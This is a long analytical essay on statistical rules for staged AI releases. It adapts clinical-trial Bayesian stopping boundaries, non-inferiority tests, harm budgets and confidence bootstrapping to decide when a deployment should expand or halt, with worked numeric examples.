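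The FDA describes several ways to choose a and c. Sponsors can calibrate them to a type I error rate, usually 2.5 percent, across all the looks. The agency considers this suitable for trials that use Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design or that use a prior with little information. Alternatively, sponsors can interpret the posterior directly, so that a probability of 0.98 means a 2 percent chance that the treatment is ineffective, and ask whether that chance is small enough. The FDA allows this if the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. Sponsors can also weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, and choose the criterion that minimises the expected loss.

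The evidence that sponsors must supply about a design depends on whether they calibrate it to the type I error rate. If they do, they report that rate and the power, usually from simulations that cover the plausible range of assumptions. If the FDA agrees that they need not, they report quantities that depend on a prior, such as the probability that a declared success is correct. The FDA wants these under several priors, including pessimistic ones, because the analysis prior may not match the truth. It warns that results are more sensitive to the analysis prior when a trial is small or its data are examined early.

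The FDA also expects sponsors to justify the prior in the protocol, with stronger reasons if the prior borrows data from earlier studies. It accepts sceptical priors as an alternative to stricter thresholds, which conflicts with the position of He and colleagues. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that sponsors who use Bayesian methods must justify all these choices and make their computations open enough for review. But Massonnaud and colleagues cite a review of 58 Bayesian platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol, and only two of them had made their simulation code public.

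An AI developer could follow the same practice without a regulator. Before a release, it would publish the prior, the schedule for examining the data and the simulation code. It would also report how often the rule would wrongly lead to wider deployment if harm rates follow the developer's prior, if they cluster near the tolerance as a sceptic might expect, and if the rate is exactly at the tolerance.

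## How would the rule be written for "safe enough to expand"?

The null hypothesis for an expansion boundary is that the harm rate is at or above the tolerance. This choice of null matters most when data are scarce. If the tolerance is one serious harm per 10,000 sessions and the system causes five, a pilot of 2,000 sessions has a 37 percent chance of showing no harm. A team that looks only for evidence of harm may well find none and expand. If the team instead presumes the system is unsafe, a pilot that small is not enough evidence to reject the presumption, even with no harms, and the team can expand only after collecting more sessions.

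Medicine uses this reversed null in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an established one. In the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the null hypothesis is C − T ≥ M, where C is the effect of the established drug, T is the effect of the new one, and M is the largest acceptable loss, fixed in advance. The new drug passes only if the upper end of the 95 percent interval for C − T is below M. In one of the guidance's examples, a trial estimates no difference between the drugs, but the new drug fails because the interval extends past M. In another, the whole interval lies between zero and M, so the new drug passes even though it is measurably worse than the old one.

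The FDA had already applied the same logic to safety, which that guidance expressly leaves aside. From December 2008, it asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show, before applying for approval, that the upper end of the interval for the ratio of cardiovascular events was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, a trial after approval would usually have to show that it was below 1.3. A drug could thus reach the market on weaker evidence and face a tighter limit later, much as in a staged release. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a later draft dropped the uniform limit after the trials had shown no excess ischaemic cardiovascular risk.

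AI developers have begun to use these tools, but they do not always follow the reasoning behind them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists non-inferiority tests and confidence bounds among the statistical methods for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use. But its example accepts a system because the estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's limit of 0.25, with no allowance for uncertainty in the estimate. By that reasoning, the pilot of 2,000 sessions would pass at once because its estimated harm rate is zero.

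### Defining the harm and the tolerance

The developer has to define a countable event before the stage begins, as cancer trials do. The protocol of *PIONEER-Panc*, a trial of several therapies for localised pancreatic cancer, counts toxicities of grade 3 or higher that are at least possibly related to the treatment and occur between the start of treatment and 30 days after it ends. That definition sets a severity, a standard of attribution and a time window. An AI developer could count injuries or losses above a stated severity that are at least possibly linked to the system's output and come to light within 30 days of the session. "At least possibly" is a good standard because it stops the developer from arguing that each new case doesn't count.

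The tolerance is a value judgement, and other industries publish theirs. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight-hours. They also cite the British nuclear regulator, which considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A release rule can likewise have two thresholds, so that the developer halts deployment above the higher harm rate and expands it only below the lower one.

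Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. They also argue that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions about advanced AI but not determine them, because risk estimates are so unreliable. This objection is strongest for catastrophes that nobody has yet observed and weaker for harms that a developer can count during a release, which are the only harms this kind of boundary can handle.

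### The boundary for one harm per 10,000 sessions

Let λ be the harm rate per 10,000 sessions, so the tolerance is λ = 1. Let t be the number of sessions observed, in units of 10,000, and x the number of harms among them. If harms are rare, independent and equally likely in every session, x follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt. The matching prior for λ is a gamma distribution, which covers positive values and has two parameters, a shape a and a rate b. Like the beta distribution in the vaccine trial, it is updated by addition, so a Gamma(a, b) prior becomes a Gamma(a + x, b + t) posterior.

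A flat prior, which treats all positive harm rates alike, corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. The posterior is then Gamma(1 + x, t), and the probability that the harm rate is below the tolerance is

Pr(λ < 1 | x, t) = 1 − e^(−t) (1 + t + t²/2! + … + t^x/x!).

The developer expands when this reaches 0.95. With no harms, the condition is e^(−t) ≤ 0.05, so t must be at least 2.996, or about 30,000 sessions. With one harm, it is (1 + t)e^(−t) ≤ 0.05, so t must be at least 4.744, or about 47,500 sessions. With two harms, t must be at least 6.296, or about 63,000 sessions.

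The term subtracted from 1 is also the probability that a system exactly at the tolerance would cause x harms or fewer, so for a single look the Bayesian rule matches a significance test exactly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to test prompts before release. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts that produce no harm keep the chance of wrongly certifying the system below 5 percent. Dividing the rate by 100 multiplies the number of prompts needed by about 100, so very rare harms need a separate discussion.

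Suppose the true harm rate is exactly one per 10,000, so any expansion would be false. The developer checks the data after 30,000, 47,500 and 63,000 sessions.

1. At the first look the expected number of harms is 3, and the chance of none is e^(−3), or 4.98 percent.
2. The system passes at the second look if it caused exactly one harm in the first 30,000 sessions and none in the next 17,500. The chance is 3e^(−3) × e^(−1.75), or 2.60 percent.
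3. To pass at the third look, it must have caused two harms by 47,500 sessions, at least one of them before 30,000, and none afterwards. The chance is e^(−6.3) × (4.75² − 1.75²)/2, or 1.79 percent.

The running totals are 5.0, 7.6 and 9.4 percent. A fourth chance, at 77,500 sessions with three harms, would bring the total to 10.8 percent. Checking the data more often would not raise these totals, because the posterior probability of safety rises with each clean session and drops with each harm, so it can first reach 0.95 only at these points. The error grows because the developer keeps extending the stage after a harm.

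Raising the threshold to 0.975 and moving the looks to match brings the total down to 4.9 percent.

| Posterior threshold | Sessions needed with 0, 1 or 2 harms | False expansion at the tolerance | Chance of passing at half the tolerance | Chance of passing at a fifth of the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30,000; 47,500; 63,000 | 9.4% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.975 | 36,900; 55,800; 72,300 | 4.9% | 36% | 85% |
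| 0.99 | 46,100; 66,400; 84,100 | 2.0% | 26% | 79% |

The last two columns give the rule's power. The first of them shows that a system twice as safe as it needs to be will usually fail a stage of this length. To be likely to pass, the developer needs either a system with a harm rate well below the tolerance or a much longer stage. The table also contains a futility boundary that requires no forecasting. If a third harm occurs before 72,300 sessions, a stage with a threshold of 0.975 cannot pass within its budget.

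The choice of prior matters more here than in the vaccine trial. A flat prior puts most of its probability on harm rates far above the tolerance, and this pessimism suits an expansion rule. A common default in trial safety monitoring has the opposite effect. Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, suggest a weak prior whose mean is the tolerable rate and whose weight is one to three patients. If a developer copied this with a mean of one harm per 10,000 sessions and a weight of one session, nearly all the prior's mass would be close to zero, and the probability that the harm rate is below the tolerance would be 0.999 before anyone had used the system. With a weight of 1,000 sessions, the developer could expand at 0.95 after only 4,800 clean sessions, and a system exactly at the tolerance would pass that first look 62 percent of the time. Martens and colleagues propose the prior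 for halting rules and calibrate the threshold to a type I error rate, which protects them from this problem but wouldn't protect a developer who skipped the calibration.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

A developer can also derive the threshold from the loss assigned to each mistake. Suppose the loss from a false expansion is 19 times the loss from a needless delay, and let p be the posterior probability that the harm rate is below the tolerance. The expected loss is 19(1 − p) for expanding and p for waiting, so expanding has a lower expected loss when p is above 19/20, or 0.95. Zhou and Ji give the general form for trials, in which the threshold equals the loss from a false success divided by the sum of the two losses. A threshold of 0.975 therefore implies a ratio of 39 to 1, and 0.99 implies 99 to 1.

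Zhou and Ji call this loss function naive because it ignores the cost of enrolling more patients. Another problem in a release is that it assigns the same loss to a harm rate slightly above the tolerance as to one 50 times higher. The loss is also the same whether the next stage reaches a thousand users or ten million, which matters when choosing that stage's size. A developer could assign larger losses to mistakes that would do more damage, as Zhou and Ji suggest for trials whose designers want to be cautious at early looks.

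The ratio is still worth stating because outsiders can dispute it more easily than an abstract probability. People who think a false expansion is 500 times as bad as a delay, for example, can see that a threshold of 0.975 is too low for them. The developer should then use the stricter of the threshold implied by its ratio and the threshold that limits false expansion to 5 percent. Otherwise, a company that considers delay very harmful could justify a threshold of 0.8.

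### Building the halting boundary

A halting boundary uses the other side of the distribution, the probability that the harm rate is above the tolerance. Trials have long had such rules. Martens and colleagues trace the Bayesian versions to Thall and Simon, who in 1994 proposed monitoring a trial by posterior probabilities, and to Geller and colleagues, who in 2003 applied a beta-binomial model to toxicities in stem cell transplants. The rule stops the trial if

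Pr(toxicity rate > tolerable rate | data) ≥ c.

According to *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, c usually lies between 0.80 and 0.95. Designers choose c by simulation so that the trial seldom stops if the toxicity rate is acceptable, such as 20 percent, and usually stops if it is unacceptable, such as 40 percent.

*Toxicity Monitoring Rule for a Two-Cohort Phase II Clinical Trial* (2026) explains that the null hypothesis of these rules is that toxicity is acceptably low. A trial that has not crossed its halting boundary has therefore not shown that the treatment is safe. In PIONEER-Panc, an arm stops if the posterior probability that its toxicity rate exceeds 30 percent is above 0.8, which happens when 5 of 10, 8 of 20, or 12 of 30 patients have toxicity. An arm with 11 of 30 continues, although the probability that its toxicity rate exceeds 30 percent is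 about three in four. A release policy that widened access whenever such a boundary had not been crossed would expand deployment on the same result.

Some trials use one posterior both to stop early and to certify safety. *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026) describes an early cancer trial with a toxicity limit of 30 percent and a flat prior. The trial stops at the interim look if the probability that toxicity exceeds the limit is too high. At the end, it certifies safety only if the probability that toxicity is below the limit is high enough.

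Copying this for rare harms requires one change, to the prior. Under the flat prior used for expansion, the posterior probability of exceeding the tolerance is still 0.95 after 500 sessions without a harm, so a halting rule would stop a deployment with no recorded harms. A workable halting prior is Gamma(1, 1), which has its mean at the tolerance, carries the weight of 10,000 sessions, and gives a starting probability of 0.37 that the system is above the tolerance. With c = 0.80, the developer halts after two harms in the first 5,300 sessions, three in the first 12,900, four in 20,800 or five in 29,000, and so on up to nine in 62,800.

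If the developer checks this boundary continuously for 63,000 sessions, a system whose harm rate is a fifth of the tolerated rate has less than a 1 percent chance of being falsely halted. The rule halts about three-quarters of systems with five times the tolerated rate within 5,300 sessions, and 96 percent within 12,900. A system exactly at the tolerated rate has a 37 percent chance of being halted. That would be too high for most drug trials, but it is acceptable here because such a system should not expand anyway.

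A halting threshold of 0.80 treats a needless halt as four times as bad as letting a harmful release continue. That weighting may suit cancer patients with few alternatives, but it is hard to defend for most AI products, whose users can often go back to the previous version. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to 0.5, and a single harm in the first 6,700 sessions is enough to halt.

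Statisticians have compared halting rules without settling on one. Martens and Logan (2024), in *Statistical rules for safety monitoring in clinical trials*, recommend Pocock's boundary or a Bayesian rule with a weak prior, because both are strict early, when stopping spares the most patients. A year later, other rules did better in simulations by Martens and colleagues. Pocock's boundary used at least half of its permitted error on the first 10 percent of patients, then became so lenient that it had the lowest power and among the highest numbers of toxicities. The rules with the fewest toxicities were Bayesian rules with a prior given as much weight as data from a quarter of the planned patients, and sequential probability ratio tests, which compare how well the data fit a tolerable toxicity rate and an excessive one.

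No stopping rule works very well in a small trial. Martens and colleagues redesigned the safety rules for a transplant trial of 30 children with sickle cell disease, in which the tolerable rate of a severe immune reaction was 15 percent. Their Bayesian rule stopped the trial falsely 5 percent of the time, and it still failed to stop one trial in five when the true rate was 35 percent.

### Harms that surface late, and harms the grader misses

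Some harms are discovered only days or weeks after the session. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring Designs for Single-Arm Clinical Trials with Multiple Outcomes* (Thall, Simon and Estey, 1995) shows how this delay can distort a rule. Suppose 40 patients enter a trial together, and half are expected to relapse or die within a year, which is an acceptable rate. By the ninth month about 15 have done so, but nobody has yet completed a year without relapse. If the investigators record failures as they happen and successes only at the end of the year, the tally is 15 failures out of 15, and the trial stops even though failures are occurring at the expected rate.

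A release dashboard is likely to count each session as harmless the moment it ends, even though harms can surface later. Thall and colleagues score every patient at the same fixed time after entry, which is safe but slow. Martens and colleagues instead count a patient followed without incident for a third of the window as a third of a patient. Suppose a system has 1,000 sessions a day and harms surface evenly over 30 days. After 30 days, the developer has logged 30,000 sessions but has the equivalent of only 15,000 fully observed sessions. The first check against the 0.975 threshold, which requires 36,900 fully observed sessions or their equivalent, would move from day 37 to day 52.

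Some harms may also never be noticed. No developer reads every session, so an automated grader, usually another model, flags the suspect ones. If the grader misses half of all harms, the logged rate is half the true rate. A clean record of 30,000 sessions then rules out a true rate of two harms per 10,000 at the 0.95 threshold, not one per 10,000 as the developer believed. Ruling out one per 10,000 would take twice as many sessions. If the developer doesn't realize the grader is missing harms, a system exactly at the tolerance looks like one at half the tolerance, and its chance of passing the calibrated boundary is 36 percent instead of 4.9 percent.

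A developer can estimate the miss rate by planting known harms in the log, but the estimate is uncertain. If the grader catches 50 of 100 planted harms, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 41 percent, and a cautious rule would use that figure. Planted harms are also probably easier to spot than real ones. False alarms do less damage because they only delay expansion. But if the grader wrongly flags one session in 1,000, false alarms alone would push the measured rate to ten times the tolerated rate, so people have to review what it flags.

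Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on the measuring procedure as well as the model, since a stricter scoring rule raises the rate even if the model stays the same. The tolerance is therefore meaningless without the grader's instructions, and a developer that changes the grader mid-stage cannot pool the counts from before and after the change.

### Several kinds of harm at once

A system can give dangerous medical advice, leak private data or help with fraud, and each kind of harm needs its own tolerance. The developer expands only if every category passes. If one category is truly above its tolerance, the chance that all of them pass cannot exceed the chance that this one does, so the chance of false expansion stays below 5 percent without any correction for testing several categories. But requiring every category to pass lowers power. If five independent categories each have an 85 percent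 chance of passing, the system passes all five only 44 percent of the time.

Halting rules have the reverse problem, because any one of them can stop the release. The original transplant trial had separate rules for early death, graft rejection and the immune reaction, each with an 8 percent chance of a false stop. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one false stop would be 22 percent. Martens and colleagues regard this inflation as an unsolved problem and say they know of no literature on it, but Thall and colleagues had partly addressed it in 1995 by modelling all outcomes together, giving each its own boundary, and then simulating the boundaries jointly.

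In one of their examples, a transplant trial aimed to raise the share of patients free of the immune reaction from 20 to 40 percent, and at first it allowed the graft rejection rate to rise by 10 percentage points above the usual 20 percent. Simulations showed that if rejection rose to 30 percent, the trial would stop only 37 percent of the time, which the clinician found too low. With the allowance cut to 5 points, the trial would stop 68 percent of the time, and still run to completion 91 percent of the time if the treatment improved both outcomes.

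The rule is harder to write for categories of harm that nobody listed in advance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a preregistered search for new types of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples. The test assumes there are at most ten such types. If none of them turns up ten times or more, the test puts the rate of every type at or below about 2.9 per 100,000, with a 5 percent error rate over all types. It also assumes that the search finds every type that occurs at least ten times, which requires a grader with perfect recall for harms it was never told to look for.

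### A fixed tolerance or a comparison with the current system

The developer could instead randomise users between the new system and the current one and require that the new one be not much worse. Changes in conditions would then cancel because they affect both groups, and so would some flaws in measurement. If the grader misses half the harms in each group, for example, the ratio of the two harm rates is unchanged. The difference between the rates is halved, however, so a margin stated as a difference becomes easier to meet.

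This is one case of a general weakness of non-inferiority trials, which "tend to reward the careless", as Schumi and Wittes write in *Through the looking glass* (2011). In their extreme example, randomisation fails so badly that each group receives an equal mixture of both treatments, and the trial would probably find the new drug non-inferior whatever the drug did. An AI trial could fail the same way if people use both versions and harms are logged against the wrong one. The FDA guidance raises a related concern about assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. A pilot would lack it if its users never asked for anything risky, because both systems would look equally harmless.

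Comparing each release with the previous one also permits slow decline. Schumi and Wittes describe "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the last but within the margin. If every release may cause up to 20 percent more harm than its predecessor, five releases can raise the harm rate to about 2.5 times its original level without any of them failing a test.

A randomised comparison also needs far more data than a test against the fixed tolerance. To rule out a doubling of the harm rate with 5 percent error and 80 percent power, when the two systems are equally safe, a developer needs about 55 harms across both groups. At one harm per 50,000 sessions, that takes about 2.75 million sessions. A test against the fixed tolerance needs at most 72,300 sessions and has slightly higher power for the same system. The fixed tolerance is therefore the better basis for the expansion boundary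 when harms are rare. Randomised comparison is more useful for common, milder harms, which accumulate fast enough to show within days whether the new version is worse.

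## How far should a release widen at each stage?

In the last section's example, 36,900 sessions without harm allowed the developer to widen access, but the boundary does not determine whether the next stage should run to 50,000 sessions or 50 million. Designers of clinical trials seldom face this question because the protocol fixes the number of patients. Launch rules for software often do not address it. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) compares the expected losses from launching a change and from rolling it back and recommends the option with the smaller loss, so it does not consider launching to a tenth of users.

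Two older methods do set the size of each stage. One, from online product testing, limits the total harm allowed across the release. The other, from autonomous vehicles, uses each period of safe operation to justify a longer one.

### Only deployment yields the evidence

The size of a stage matters because the same sessions produce both the evidence and the harm. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe a cyclic dependency in which only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but nobody can justify deployment at scale while that uncertainty is so large.

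Suppose a developer collects 100 million miles of road data and drives 10 million miles of tests without incident. A hazard that arises on average once per 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the data and a 90 percent chance of being absent from the tests. If there are 50 such hazards, about 18 will be missing from the data, and vehicles on the road will encounter one of those 18 about every 5.5 million miles.

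Koopman and Wagner would let a developer deploy a car once its expected level of safety is acceptable, even if the error bars still include unacceptable levels. The developer must first have tested the car as much as is practical, followed rigorous engineering practice, built a strong safety culture and committed to learning from every incident in the field, including near misses. They say that even before a small pilot, someone must decide that the car is safe enough for one, but they give no way to calculate how small the pilot should be.

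### A budget for harm

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, give one. They wrote for technology companies that release product updates in phases, where the danger is lost business. The company decides how much total loss it will accept over the whole release, and how small the probability of exceeding that amount must be. If B is the budget, δ the permitted probability and H the total harm after the last of T stages, the requirement is

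Pr(H > B) ≤ δ.

The company then divides δ among the stages. Stage t gets a share Δ_t, and the shares must satisfy

(1 − Δ_1)(1 − Δ_2) … (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Before each stage, the company uses the posterior to forecast the harm from groups of different sizes. It chooses the largest group for which the probability of exceeding the budget by the end of that stage, given the data so far, is at most Δ_t. If no group meets this limit, nobody new gets the update. A release that was within budget before a stage therefore has at least a 1 − Δ_t chance of still being within budget after it. Multiplying these chances across all stages gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the whole release stays within budget.

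In the original, the harm is the difference between how users fared with the update and how they would have fared without it, which nobody can observe directly. The division of risk also works for other definitions of harm, so an AI developer could count harmful events instead. Suppose it accepts a 5 percent chance of more than ten harms in total, and divides that risk into equal shares over three stages. Each stage's share is 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or 1.70 percent. The tolerance is again one harm per 10,000 sessions, and the prior is the halting boundary's Gamma(1, 1). The chance of more than ten harms in the first m × 10,000 sessions is then (m/(1 + m))^11, which stays below 1.70 percent up to 22,286 sessions.

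If the developer runs 22,000 sessions, the size of the second stage depends on what happened in them.

| Harms in the first 22,000 sessions | Largest second stage (sessions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71,300 |
| 2 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 8,800 |
| 10 | about 50 |

After a clean second stage of 71,000 sessions, the third could have nearly 230,000. The release grows quickly after good results and nearly stops when the budget runs out.

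The 5 percent limit holds on average over the prior, like the Bayesian guarantee for repeated looks. A system with five times the tolerated harm rate would cause an average of 11 harms in the first 22,000 sessions and would have a 54 percent chance of exceeding the budget in that stage. The prior assigns only a 0.7 percent probability to rates that high. A developer that is more concerned about such rates could limit the first stage to 10,000 sessions, which would reduce that system's chance of exceeding the budget in that stage to 1.4 percent.

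The budget also does not replace the other boundaries. After five harms in 22,000 sessions, which is more than twice the tolerated rate, the budget still permits 8,800 more sessions, although the halting boundary would already have stopped the release. The budget limits how much use a developer can risk while still finding out whether the system is safe enough.

### How well the budget holds

Li and colleagues mostly model outcomes as normally distributed, so they can find the size of the next group by solving a quadratic equation. Their simulations have ten stages of 500 users each, a budget of 500 units of loss, a permitted risk of 5 percent and a very weak prior. With these settings, 13 users get the update in the first stage. If those 13 and the comparison group both average zero, 206 can get it in the second. The algorithm never gives the update to more than half of the users, the split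 at which the comparison has the most statistical power, so going from half to everyone is a separate decision.

In four simulated scenarios with a stable effect, the release exceeded its budget about 1.2 percent of the time. In a fifth scenario, the update became more harmful at every stage, and Li and colleagues report that the method failed to control the risk. The method forecast each stage from the average of earlier stages, where the harm was always milder.

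They also applied the method to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating the individual outcomes because the real ones were private. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without an explicit budget, but it was close to what the algorithm would produce with a budget of 1,500 units, of which only 400 were available in the early stages, and a permitted risk of 1 percent. An outsider could use the same calculation to estimate how much harm an AI developer implicitly accepted in a past release schedule.

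The method depends on four assumptions, and an AI release can break all of them.

The basic model assumes that outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution at every stage. Li and colleagues show that the limit still holds approximately if later outcomes are no worse on average than earlier ones and the estimates of their variability are accurate or cautious. But a developer that starts with its own staff and invited customers should expect later users to try riskier things.

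It also assumes no interference, meaning that one person's outcome does not depend on who else has the system. This assumption is reasonable for a redesigned menu. But someone who uses an AI system to write scam messages harms people who may never have used it, and their losses will not appear in the log.

The developer must also measure the harm from one stage before it chooses the size of the next. If use doubles every week and each harm is equally likely to surface at any time in the 30 days after it occurs, only about 32 percent of the harms caused so far will be known at any time. A developer that has logged three of its ten permitted harms may therefore have already caused about nine.

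Finally, harms must be measured on a common scale so that they can be added. Ten wrong refunds may be ten times as bad as one, but no number of them is obviously equivalent to a death. The developer can avoid converting between harms by setting a separate budget for each kind, but must then stay within every budget at once.

Li and colleagues avoid the cyclic dependency by not requiring evidence that the update is safe before the first stage. The company needs only a prior and a limit on the loss it is willing to bear. With an AI system, though, the loss usually falls on people other than those who set the limit.

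### Letting safe operation justify more operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider systems that should cause no accidents in early use. They ask how much longer a vehicle type that has had no mishaps so far can operate before the probability of one becomes unacceptable, and they call that amount of future operation the confidence horizon.

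The calculation starts from P, the probability before any operation that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. It comes from testing, verification and experience with similar systems. If there is a fault, let q be the resulting probability of a mishap per trip. After n trips without a mishap, the probability of m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

Nobody knows q, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that makes the answer lowest. Strigini and Povyakalo proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that no other prior with the same P gives a lower answer. The worst q is in the middle of the range, because a system that failed on most trips would already have been exposed, and one that hardly ever failed would pose little danger.

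Take P = 0.9 and a future five times as long as the past, and write y for (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past trips. The expression becomes

(0.9 + 0.1y⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1y),

which is smallest at y = 0.69, where it equals 0.94. The most dangerous faulty system therefore had a 69 percent chance of a clean record so far, but has only a 16 percent chance of getting through the next period. Only the ratio of future to past operation matters, so one table covers every case.

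| Future operation, as a multiple of past | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Past operation adds the most confidence when the next stage is short compared with it. If the next stage is 100 times as long as everything before it, the developer must have nearly all the confidence it wants before counting past operation.

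Bishop and colleagues apply this to a fleet of test cars, each driving 10,000 km a month. The decision maker is 80 percent confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million km, and wants 90 percent confidence that there will be no accident in the next period. According to the table, the fleet can drive three times as far in that period as it has driven so far.

1. One car drives for a month without an accident. This supports three more vehicle-months, so three cars can drive in the second month.
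2. After the second month the total is four vehicle-months, which supports 12 more. The example puts nine cars on the road.
3. After the third month the total is 13, which supports 39 more. If the fleet stays at nine cars, that is 4.3 months of driving.

Treating an accident rate of one per 100 million km as zero makes little difference, because over the first 100 vehicle-months that rate adds at most about one percentage point to the risk.

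The horizon shrinks quickly in calendar time when a fleet grows. In another example, five vehicles operate for 24 months, and P is high enough to support five times as much operation again. Their 120 vehicle-months support 600 more, which would take those five vehicles ten years. If the manufacturer adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet uses up the 600 in ten months, 50 by the old vehicles and 550 by the new ones. Starting with three new vehicles a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. An AI developer that opens access to a million new users a week would have to convert sessions to days in the same way to see how soon it would use up the operation its evidence supports.

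Bishop and colleagues use the prior to resolve the cyclic dependency. The first car can be deployed without a road record because, even before any driving, the probability of a mishap is at most 1 − P, or 20 percent in the test-fleet example. The method therefore depends heavily on the prior being right. The 90 percent confidence applies to each period separately, and the risk over the life of the fleet could approach 20 percent. A harm budget instead divides one total risk among all the stages.

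The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think this is realistic for a vehicle in a mine or factory, but not for a consumer car that gets frequent updates. They also doubt that anyone could be very confident that a complex machine-learning system has no faults. They suggest using the probability that its failure rate is below some small bound instead, but that bound then limits how good the forecast can be. If a developer knows only that its system's harm rate is at most one per 10,000 sessions, it can be sure of only a 37 percent chance of getting through the next 10,000 sessions without a harm.

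Under confidence bootstrapping, a single mishap erases all the confidence built up so far. That makes sense after a fatal crash in the first 100,000 km, but not after one wrong refund. For AI systems, a harm budget therefore suits frequent, limited harms, and confidence bootstrapping suits severe harms that should never happen during a pilot.

### Work since 2025

Recent work extends both methods and adds other ways to limit a stage. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) uses a rule similar to the harm budget. It chooses the strategy with the best expected outcome among those unlikely to exceed a cumulative cost limit. Such a rule depends on estimates of the upper tail of the cost, because that is where budget overruns occur. Once a new strategy departs from past behaviour, methods that reweight past data estimate this tail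 much less reliably than the average.

Two papers continue the work on confidence bootstrapping. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much an old safety record is worth after conditions change. In their example, if an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car is at least as safe in summer as in winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records that count failures without separating them by type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. An AI developer's incident log could have the same defect if it did not distinguish needless refusals from dangerous answers.

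*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how differently a new system may behave from a trusted older one, rather than the number of users. The method takes logged outputs of the older system, each marked as harmful or not, and reweights them by how much more or less often the new system would produce them. It uses the reweighted outputs to find how far the new system can depart from the old one while keeping expected harm within a chosen limit. When the new system runs, a filter rejects some of its outputs to keep it within that range.

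This is a third answer to the cyclic dependency, because the evidence for the first day of deployment comes from a system already in use. It assumes that the environment stays the same, and it limits average harm, which is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. The filter also keeps the new system from doing anything the old one never did, so it would block the abilities for which a developer most needs evidence.

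### When a small first stage limits little

Both older methods rely on small groups suffering small harms, but some harms do not scale with the size of the release. If one user of an AI system builds a computer worm that spreads worldwide, the damage is the same whether the release reached 10,000 people or 100 million. A small stage does make such a user less likely to have access. If one user in a million would do this, a random group of 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of including one. But a clean record from that group is almost no evidence about whether the other 100 million include such a user.

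If the harm budget is zero, even one harm is a disaster. With a gamma prior of the shape used above, the probability of getting through m sessions without harm is w/(w + m), where w is the weight of the prior in sessions. To keep the total risk to 5 percent, the sessions in all stages together can total at most 5.3 percent of w. Reaching 100 million sessions would therefore require a prior worth 1.9 billion sessions, however many stages the release has. Stopping after the first harm is too late to prevent the disaster, so a staged release that continues to full size carries the same total risk as an immediate one.

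Under confidence bootstrapping, a release could continue indefinitely, but only because the method assigns some probability, P, to the system having no faults. To keep the total risk of disaster below 5 percent however long the system runs, P must be at least 0.95 before release. Almost all of that confidence has to come from earlier work, such as a safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable, high-impact failures.

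Irreversible harms also violate a condition in the proof by Li and colleagues, which requires that a stage with no users causes no harm. A developer can close a hosted service but cannot recall downloaded model weights, so harm from them would continue after the release stopped. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) therefore recommends that developers start with hosted access, which they can update or withdraw, and publish weights only when they are confident that the weights pose minimal systemic risk.

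For harms like these, restricting what the system can do may help more than restricting who can use it. For example, an agent that can draft payments but not send them cannot lose anyone's money, however many people use it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a trial stage for updates to AI agents that can limit the classes of tools, the number of tool calls, the kinds of data and the running time, as well as the share of requests. It also points out that restoring the old version does not reverse an agent's earlier effects on the outside world.

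Evidence from a restricted stage may not carry over to the next one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that the closer human oversight in pilots can hide coordination problems that emerge once people step back. For example, a thousand days of drafting payments without a problem supports letting a system draft more of them, but sending payments needs its own prior.

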